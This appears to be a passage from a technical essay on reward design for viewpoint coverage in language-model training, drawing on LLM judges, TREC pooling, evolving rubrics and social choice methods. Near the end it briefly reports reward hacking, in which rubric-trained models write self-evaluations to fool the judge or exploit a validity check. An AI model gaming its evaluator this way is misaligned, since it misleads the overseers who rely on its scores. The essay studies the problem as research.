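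*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models' assessments of research ideas with experts'. The models gave plausible reasons, but their scores differed substantially from the experts' and avoided both extremes. A judge that avoids extreme scores might give the residents' vote and the canoes similar middling scores, making it hard to set a threshold between them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models and people about which arguments change minds. The models gave less weight to novelty and more to signs of credibility than people did.

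Fluent writing may mislead judges even more. Kim and colleagues gave six evaluators pairs of essays in which a person and a model made the same main argument. Five preferred the model's essay in 89% to 100% of debates. The sixth, a reward model for creative writing, had no clear preference. Most such evaluators would probably give a well-written case for an invented view a higher score than a clumsy statement of a view that someone holds.

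Using several judges helps less than one might expect. On human rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that models agreed with one another far more than with trained annotators. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models the effect of such shared errors on a majority vote. Let $p$ be the accuracy of one judge and $\rho$ the correlation between judges' errors. The chance $q$ that the judges are right varies from case to case, following a beta distribution:

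$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\ (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

A majority vote of five judges, each right 70% of the time, would be right in 84% of cases if their errors were independent, but in only 72% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. If all five are biased against unfamiliar arguments, their agreement is no reason to reject one.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared a judge's assessments of arguments on one topic with those of 288 people. The judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time and was usually at least as close to the group as an individual member was. Training on human ratings can also help. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, general-purpose models' ratings of summaries correlated at no more than 0.4 with participants' ratings, while a small model trained on 3,600 human assessments reached about 0.48. Each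 human score came from one person, so even an ideal judge's correlation would be well below 1.

These experiments tested novelty, persuasion, legal reasoning and the quality of arguments and summaries, which are related to whether a view is defensible but don't measure it directly. The results are still enough reason not to let a judge model reject unfamiliar views on its own. A judge could more safely discard only obvious nonsense and pass doubtful cases to people.

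### False balance and limited space

A reward for distinctness doesn't test whether a view is defensible, and even if it did so perfectly, a response shouldn't necessarily include every view that passed. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff documented the best-known example of the resulting problem in *Balance as Bias* (2004). They examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation explained it, although climate scientists had by then largely agreed that people were contributing.

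A diversity reward could teach a model to do the same, since the two explanations are clearly distinct and a model can argue for either fluently. Mentioning the minority explanation isn't necessarily false balance if the response also says how little evidence supports it, but a reward that counts views gives no credit for describing the evidence. The problem can also affect questions about values, because people often support a value judgment with a factual reason. For example, someone who wants to reopen streets because traffic has moved to poorer districts is making a claim that traffic counts could refute.

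Extra views also leave less room for each one. Fu and colleagues' models typically write answers of about 330 tokens, which allows about 66 tokens each for five views but only 25 each for thirteen. That may be too short to explain a widely held view rather than just state it. Rewards that compare samples, such as DARLING's, can push out common views more directly, because they give a view less reward the more often it appears across the samples.

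Models may more often leave out views that people hold than add views that no one holds. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models as summarizers and found that they systematically underrepresented minority views, even though the prompt included what people had written to express them.

### Mill's case for unpopular arguments

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic argument for hearing views that most people reject. Mill gave three reasons, none of which depends on how many people hold the view. An unpopular opinion may be true, or it may contain part of a truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will hold the true opinion as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.

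Mill extended the argument to objections nobody is making. If an important truth has no opponents, he wrote, "it is indispensable to imagine them" and to give them the strongest arguments a skillful devil's advocate could devise. Mill's position is the best philosophical support for rewarding a model for arguments that no list or survey contains.

Mill's argument doesn't support rewarding every distinct view, however. He opposed silencing opinions, which is different from requiring every answer to include them, and he thought that in mathematics all the argument is on one side. His devil's advocate also has to find the strongest objection, while a diversity reward only requires a different one. Mill doubted that a secondhand account of an opinion was enough and wanted people to hear it from those who believe it and defend it in earnest, a standard that a language model's summary of a view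 nobody holds can't meet.

Mill's reasoning suggests testing a new argument by asking whether people who hold the existing positions would need to answer it. For example, supporters and opponents of car-free streets would both have to explain why residents shouldn't decide, but neither would have to explain why the city shouldn't use canoes. Agencies apply a similar standard to comments. They must respond to any significant comment, even if they reject it or only one person made it.

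### What weighting by prevalence settles

A designer could include minority views but limit their influence by weighting each view by the share of people who hold it, as OvertonBench's weighted score does. A view that nobody holds would get no weight, so inventing one wouldn't raise a model's score. Splitting one view into two would also leave its total weight unchanged, whereas under equal weights the total would increase.

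The same weights penalize a model only slightly for leaving out a minority. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three different answers, and a model assigns those answers probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%. The model looks accurate because it misplaces only 10% of the probability, but it omits the answer that one person in ten chose. They note that protecting minorities, matching a population's frequencies and helping the worst-served group may each justify different weights. Choosing between these aims requires a judgment about what the model is for, which can't be derived from a survey.

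The designer also has to decide whose views to count. On the causes of global warming, weights based on the general public would give doubters more influence than weights based on climate scientists. In *DOCKET*, individuals account for about 7.7 million comments and labor unions for about 5,500, but one union may speak for thousands of workers. The largest campaign in the collection sent about 98,000 nearly identical comments. Spangher and colleagues count these once, which treats public comment as a collection of arguments rather than a vote.

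Prevalence is more useful for deciding how much space to give a view than whether to include it. It also doesn't help in judging new arguments. When someone first proposes a residents' vote, almost no one else holds that view, and it can spread only if other people hear the proposal.

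## Can the list be kept open during training?

If a reference set could accept new entries during training, a proposal such as the residents' vote could earn credit before it had a following. Researchers have built several kinds of open list, mostly for purposes other than representing opinions. The oldest comes from search-engine evaluation, where an item missing from the list can count as unjudged instead of wrong.

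### Treating unlisted items as unjudged

To measure a search engine's recall, testers need to know every relevant document for a query, but nobody can read half a million documents for each of fifty queries. TREC, a long-running series of workshops on search, uses a shortcut called pooling. Many search systems submit their rankings, the organizers combine the top documents from each (often the top 100), and people judge everything in this pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

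Zobel concluded in *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998) that pooling had probably missed many relevant documents, which made recall look better than it was. Comparisons between systems still seemed reliable. NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, gives a likely reason in its summary of the study: the missing documents were spread about evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics.

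A system that searches in an unusual way may be scored too low. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes one that built its queries from documents people had judged relevant in an earlier collection. It put 2,750 documents into the pool, including 405 relevant ones that no other system had found. Without its own contributions to the pool, its score would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266. A model with unusual but defensible opinions runs the same risk when more conventional models supply the reference set.

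However, deep pools can remain fairly complete. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) reports a new round of judging that used modern systems on a collection from 1999. The judging found 158 relevant documents beyond the roughly 4,700 already known, and no new ones for 18 of the 50 topics. No reference set of opinions has been built from nearly as much searching.

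Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure that ignores unjudged documents. If $R$ is the number of documents judged relevant, then

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r} \left(1 - \frac{|n \text{ ranked higher than } r|}{R}\right)$$

where $r$ is a relevant document that the system retrieved and $n$ is one of the first $R$ documents in its ranking that people judged *irrelevant*. Suppose $R$ is 2 and a system returns a relevant document, an unjudged one, an irrelevant one and another relevant one, in that order. The first relevant document scores 1 and the second scores 1/2, so bpref is 0.75. Ten more unjudged documents anywhere in the ranking would leave it at 0.75, while ordinary precision would drop from 2/4 to 2/14.

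To test bpref, Buckley and Voorhees deleted judgments at random and checked whether the ranking of systems changed. In the noisiest of three collections, the ranking stayed nearly the same until half the judgments had been deleted. But random deletion is an easy test, because it removes ordinary and unusual documents alike. They warn that a sufficiently novel system might retrieve documents for reasons that no system in the pool shared, and bpref might then score it unfairly.

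A response doesn't rank its viewpoints, but a tester could still compute validity using only the viewpoints that people have judged. The tester would need a second list for rejected views, much like the list of unreasonable answers that Sorensen and colleagues suggested. A response with three listed viewpoints and the residents' vote would then score 3/3, because nobody has judged the vote. If the response had the canoes instead of the vote, and somebody had rejected the canoes, it would score 3/4. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes another option for search, which is to report the range of possible scores. For the response with the vote, that range is 0.75 to 1.

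This makes measurement fairer but does little for training. OP-GRPO already gives an unlisted view no credit and no penalty for being unlisted, as bpref does with an unjudged document. A list of rejected views would let the reward penalize canoes, but the policy could switch to hovercraft, which isn't on the list. The reward can credit the residents' vote only if a person or an automated judge evaluates it.

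### Updating the criteria as the model learns

Some training programs have a language model do this judging continuously. They reward responses with rubrics, the weighted lists of criteria that MoReBench also uses, and revise the rubrics as the policy changes. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. Each prompt starts with a few permanent criteria, which a language model writes after searching for relevant documents. At every training step, the program then does the following:

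1. Sample several reports from the policy.
2. Show them to a language model, along with the current criteria, and ask for new ones. Positive criteria describe a strength or a piece of knowledge that the rubric lacks. Negative ones describe bad habits, such as copying sources word for word.
3. Score the reports on all criteria and update the policy.
4. Delete any added criterion on which all the reports score the same. Rank the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keep a fixed number from the top.

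Training with only the initial criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training went on.

If the list held viewpoints instead of criteria, the last step would delete a viewpoint once every response mentioned it, and nothing would then reward the policy for continuing to mention it. If four of eight responses mention the residents' vote, the standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible. If one does, it is 0.33, and if all eight do, it is zero and the program deletes the vote from the list. The rule keeps viewpoints that separate the current responses, regardless of whether they are defensible.

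Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add to rubrics written by people. Their program pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version, and a language model turns the differences into new criteria, about eight per prompt after removing duplicates. They also prove a bound that explains why missing criteria matter. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, and $w_I$ contains the weights of the unlisted ones. Then

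$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{list}}\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2}\; \|w_I\|_1$$

The left side is the gap between the update the true reward would produce and the one the list produces. The right side is a measure of the policy's sensitivity multiplied by the total weight of the criteria missing from the list, so adding a true criterion lowers the bound. But the proof assumes that every criterion on the list is true, so it doesn't cover the damage from adding a bad one.

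In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. They give "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable statement that the rubric overlooks. That statement is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a program that added it as a criterion would reward a mistake.

Three papers extend the idea. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric-writing model alongside the policy, and rewards it partly for writing rubrics that resemble ones prepared in advance. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) switches to training the rubric writer only when the policy's rewards have become too similar to learn from. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write video scripts, and replaces a criterion only when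 every current script fully satisfies it.

| Method | Test | Fixed criteria | Changing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | The same, corrected for length | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Ding and colleagues, 4B model | Medical questions | 27.8 | 36.6 |
| Ding and colleagues, 8B model | Medical questions | 38.3 | 42.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Average of eight benchmarks | 71.1 | 73.0 |
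| Tian and colleagues | Video scripts | 72.0 | 75.8 |

Every method beats fixed criteria in its own paper, but methods do much less well when other researchers run them. When Ding and colleagues reran Rezaei and colleagues' method on the smaller model, it scored 8.0, against 27.8 for fixed rubrics. Tian and colleagues adapted the DR Tulu method to scripts, and it scored 70.4, against 72.0 for fixed rubrics. Three other methods in the comparison by Chen and colleagues scored between 68.6 and 71.3. Changing the criteria can help, but the results depend heavily on the details, and researchers presumably tune their own method more carefully than its competitors.

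Tian and colleagues also compared different kinds of new criteria. Those that penalized a flaw in the current scripts raised the average by 3.82 points, while those that rewarded a good quality, as crediting an unlisted view would, raised it by only 1.98. Their results on forgetting are more reassuring, since the scripts mostly kept satisfying criteria that the program had replaced.

All these systems aim for answers, such as accurate medical advice or a coherent plot, that are better by a roughly common standard. None measured whether a response represented more opinions.

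### Letting participants add entries

People can also extend a list themselves. Salganik and Karen Levy designed the wiki survey, in which respondents see two possible answers to a question and choose the better one. They can vote on as many pairs as they like and add their own answers. If the survey's owner approves a new answer, later respondents vote on it too. An answer's score is the estimated percentage chance that it would beat a randomly chosen answer for a randomly chosen respondent.

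In 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office used a wiki survey to ask how to make the city greener. It started with 25 ideas from earlier public outreach. Over about four months, 1,436 people cast 31,893 votes and submitted 464 more ideas, and most of the highest-scoring ideas came from these submissions. But submissions outnumbered the original ideas by almost 19 to 1. If the two groups had been equally good on average and the city had approved every submission, residents' ideas would have taken about 95% of the top places by chance. Still, the result shows that officials were missing popular ideas even after consulting the public.

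The score is a poor test of whether a view belongs in a reference set. A proposal that 5% of people love and everyone else dislikes will lose most comparisons, though it may well be defensible. Polis, the system whose grouping method OvertonBench adapted, suits minority views better. Its participants also write short statements, but they vote on one at a time instead of comparing two. A statement that only a small group supports can therefore stand out as that group's position. In both systems, statements that arrive late get fewer votes, and moderators have to remove nonsense and duplicates.

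Neither system could update the list fast enough for each training step, but both could supply a new list between training runs. Newer tools may shorten the wait for a new list. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) builds clustering, reflection and ranking into the survey, so researchers don't need a separate round for each.

### Writing statements and testing them on people

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually starts from a short list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) drops that assumption and lets a language model write the options. The aim is a small set of statements that represents a population, and the model has two jobs. It predicts how strongly a given person would endorse a given statement, using that person's survey answers, and it writes statements that a given group would endorse. To produce $k$ statements for $n$ people, the procedure repeats these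 steps $k$ times:

1. Write a statement that some $n/k$ of the remaining people would endorse as strongly as possible.
2. Assign it to the $n/k$ people who like it best.
3. Set those people aside.

In a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by a set of five statements. A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), extends the guarantees to a model that does the two tasks imperfectly.

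With $n$ people and $k$ statements, the method guarantees representation to any group of at least $n/k$ people who would all endorse some statement. In the invented survey of 60 people about car-free streets, five statements would cover groups of 12 or more, and only two of the ten viewpoints had that many holders. Covering a single person would take 60 statements. The method therefore works well for finding wording that real groups accept, but it can easily miss rare views.

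The list does at least preserve disagreement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) addresses a related problem, where the output is one statement for the whole group. Such a statement would obscure the differing positions that a reference set needs to include.

### A reward that combines both

A coverage reward could borrow from all of this by giving a small credit to unlisted views that pass a validity check. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers. Fu and colleagues, whose reward it extends, kept their lists closed, and none of the evolving-rubric systems above tested such a reward on contested questions. Let

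$$R = 1.5\,\frac{m}{L} + U + c\,a$$

where $m$ is the number of matches on a list of length $L$, $U$ is the uniqueness score, and $a$ is the number of distinct unlisted views that pass the check. The credit for each of these is $c$. Coverage rises smoothly here instead of in OP-GRPO's steps, because with the steps a fifth listed view earns nothing and an unlisted one would be worth more. On the list of five, each match earns 0.3. Let $c$ be 0.1.

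The check can mistakenly fail a defensible view or pass an indefensible one. Suppose a fair check passes 70% of defensible views and 20% of indefensible ones, while a check biased toward familiar opinions passes only 30% of defensible unlisted views and the same 20% of indefensible ones. The table gives the average reward before format points.

| Response | Closed list | Perfect check | Fair check | Biased check |
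|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four listed viewpoints | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| The same four, plus the residents' vote | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.57 | 1.53 |
| The same four, plus the canoes | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| The same four, plus ten absurd views | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| All five listed viewpoints | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Three listed viewpoints, plus the residents' vote | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.23 |

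With a perfect check, the reward works as intended. The vote earns something, the canoes earn nothing, and a listed view still earns more than either. With a fair check, ten absurd views earn more than one good one, because the check accepts about two of the ten. Limiting the number of credited views would reduce this problem, but a policy would still gain by filling its quota with nonsense.

Keeping the credit small offers less protection than it appears to, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three of four responses score 1.5 and the fourth scores $c$ more because it gets credit for the canoes, the fourth has an advantage of +1.73, however small $c$ is.

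The obvious remedy is to subtract a little for each view that fails the check. The next table gives the average advantage of the fourth response in such a group:

| | Residents' vote | Canoes |
|---|---|---|
| Fair check, no penalty | +1.21 | +0.35 |
| Biased check, no penalty | +0.52 | +0.35 |
| Fair check, with penalty | +0.69 | −1.04 |
| Biased check, with penalty | −0.69 | −1.04 |

The penalty removes the incentive to mention canoes. But if the check is biased, mentioning the vote is now worse for the model than under a closed list, where it carried no penalty. In a group like this one, any penalty discourages every view that fails the check more than half the time. A designer who can't measure the check's error rate on unfamiliar defensible views would do better to leave the penalty out and limit the number of credits.

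How much nonsense gets credit also depends on what the policy proposes. If half of its unlisted views are defensible, 78% of those that pass the fair check will be too. If only one in ten is defensible, the figure falls to 28%. Like the minimal criterion in novelty search, the check works best when most candidates are already sensible. Adding every view that passes to the reference set would make things worse, because views that passed by mistake would then earn as much as any other listed view (0.25 each on a list of six) without being checked again.

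### What an open list costs

A growing list makes scores hard to compare. A response that covers four of five viewpoints scores 0.8, but if the list gains three more, the same response scores 0.5. *TREC-COVID* (2020), a search collection that grew in rounds during the pandemic, had a similar problem. Each round removed the documents already judged, so scores seemed to get worse over time. Anyone who trains on an open list needs a separate, frozen list to tell whether the model is improving. Training rewards can't replace the frozen list, since Shao and colleagues found that higher rewards did not necessarily mean better results on their benchmarks.

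Training will also reward the policy for exploiting weaknesses in the check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on rubrics have written long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. To get credit for canoes, a model might add that many residents already support them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines hacking as training that increases the bias. By that account, the 20% in the fair check is a starting value that would rise as the policy learned which kinds of nonsense pass.

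*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a defense that takes little extra work. At each training step, the program leaves out a random part of every rubric, so the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed set of criteria. Leaving out 30% to 50% works best. In tests on medical and science questions, this improved scores from a stronger judge that wasn't used in training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs weak criteria before training starts. Neither defense helps if the judge can't tell a good unfamiliar view from a bad one.

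Errors are harder to detect when the evaluator shares the policy's blind spots. Ding and colleagues warn that training both from the same base model may amplify the biases they share. Their results show why an outside standard, such as prepared rubrics, matters. Without the rubrics, their smaller model improved from 22.5 to 34.0 on the medical test most like its training data, but fell from 56.0 to 41.7 on a second set of medical questions. With the rubrics, it rose to 60.5 on the second set.

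Shao and colleagues got better results. Their method gained 4.4 points over imitation training when the policy's own starting model wrote the criteria and did the judging, compared with 5.7 when GPT-4.1 and its smaller version did so. But their benchmarks can't detect an opinion that both the policy and the judge overlook.

The proposals can add to the list only what the policy already says. Rezaei and colleagues, for example, tell their model to base every new criterion on one of the two responses in front of it and not on its own knowledge. This keeps the model from inventing requirements, but it also excludes any point missing from both responses. Such points have to come from people or documents. Shao and colleagues have some evidence that documents help. Initial criteria written after a web search led to an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria written without one.

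Human review would catch many of these errors, but the volume is a problem. Suppose training uses 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, and every response contains five unlisted views. At 30 seconds per view, reviewing all 400,000 once would take more than 3,300 hours. If a matcher could merge them into five distinct views per prompt, review would take about 420 hours, or three times that with three reviewers per view. However, reviewers would never see a view that the matcher had wrongly merged into another.

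Search evaluators can use such hours better with move-to-front pooling, which Buckley and colleagues describe. Each system has a priority that drops when a judge finds one of its documents irrelevant and returns to the maximum when a judge finds one relevant. The method finds as many relevant documents as ordinary pooling with far fewer judgments. Reviewers of opinions could treat models, survey participants and public comments as the competing sources, and read first from whichever had recently produced views worth keeping. They would need to reserve some time for the other sources, because a source with a poor record may still be the only one to suggest the residents' vote.
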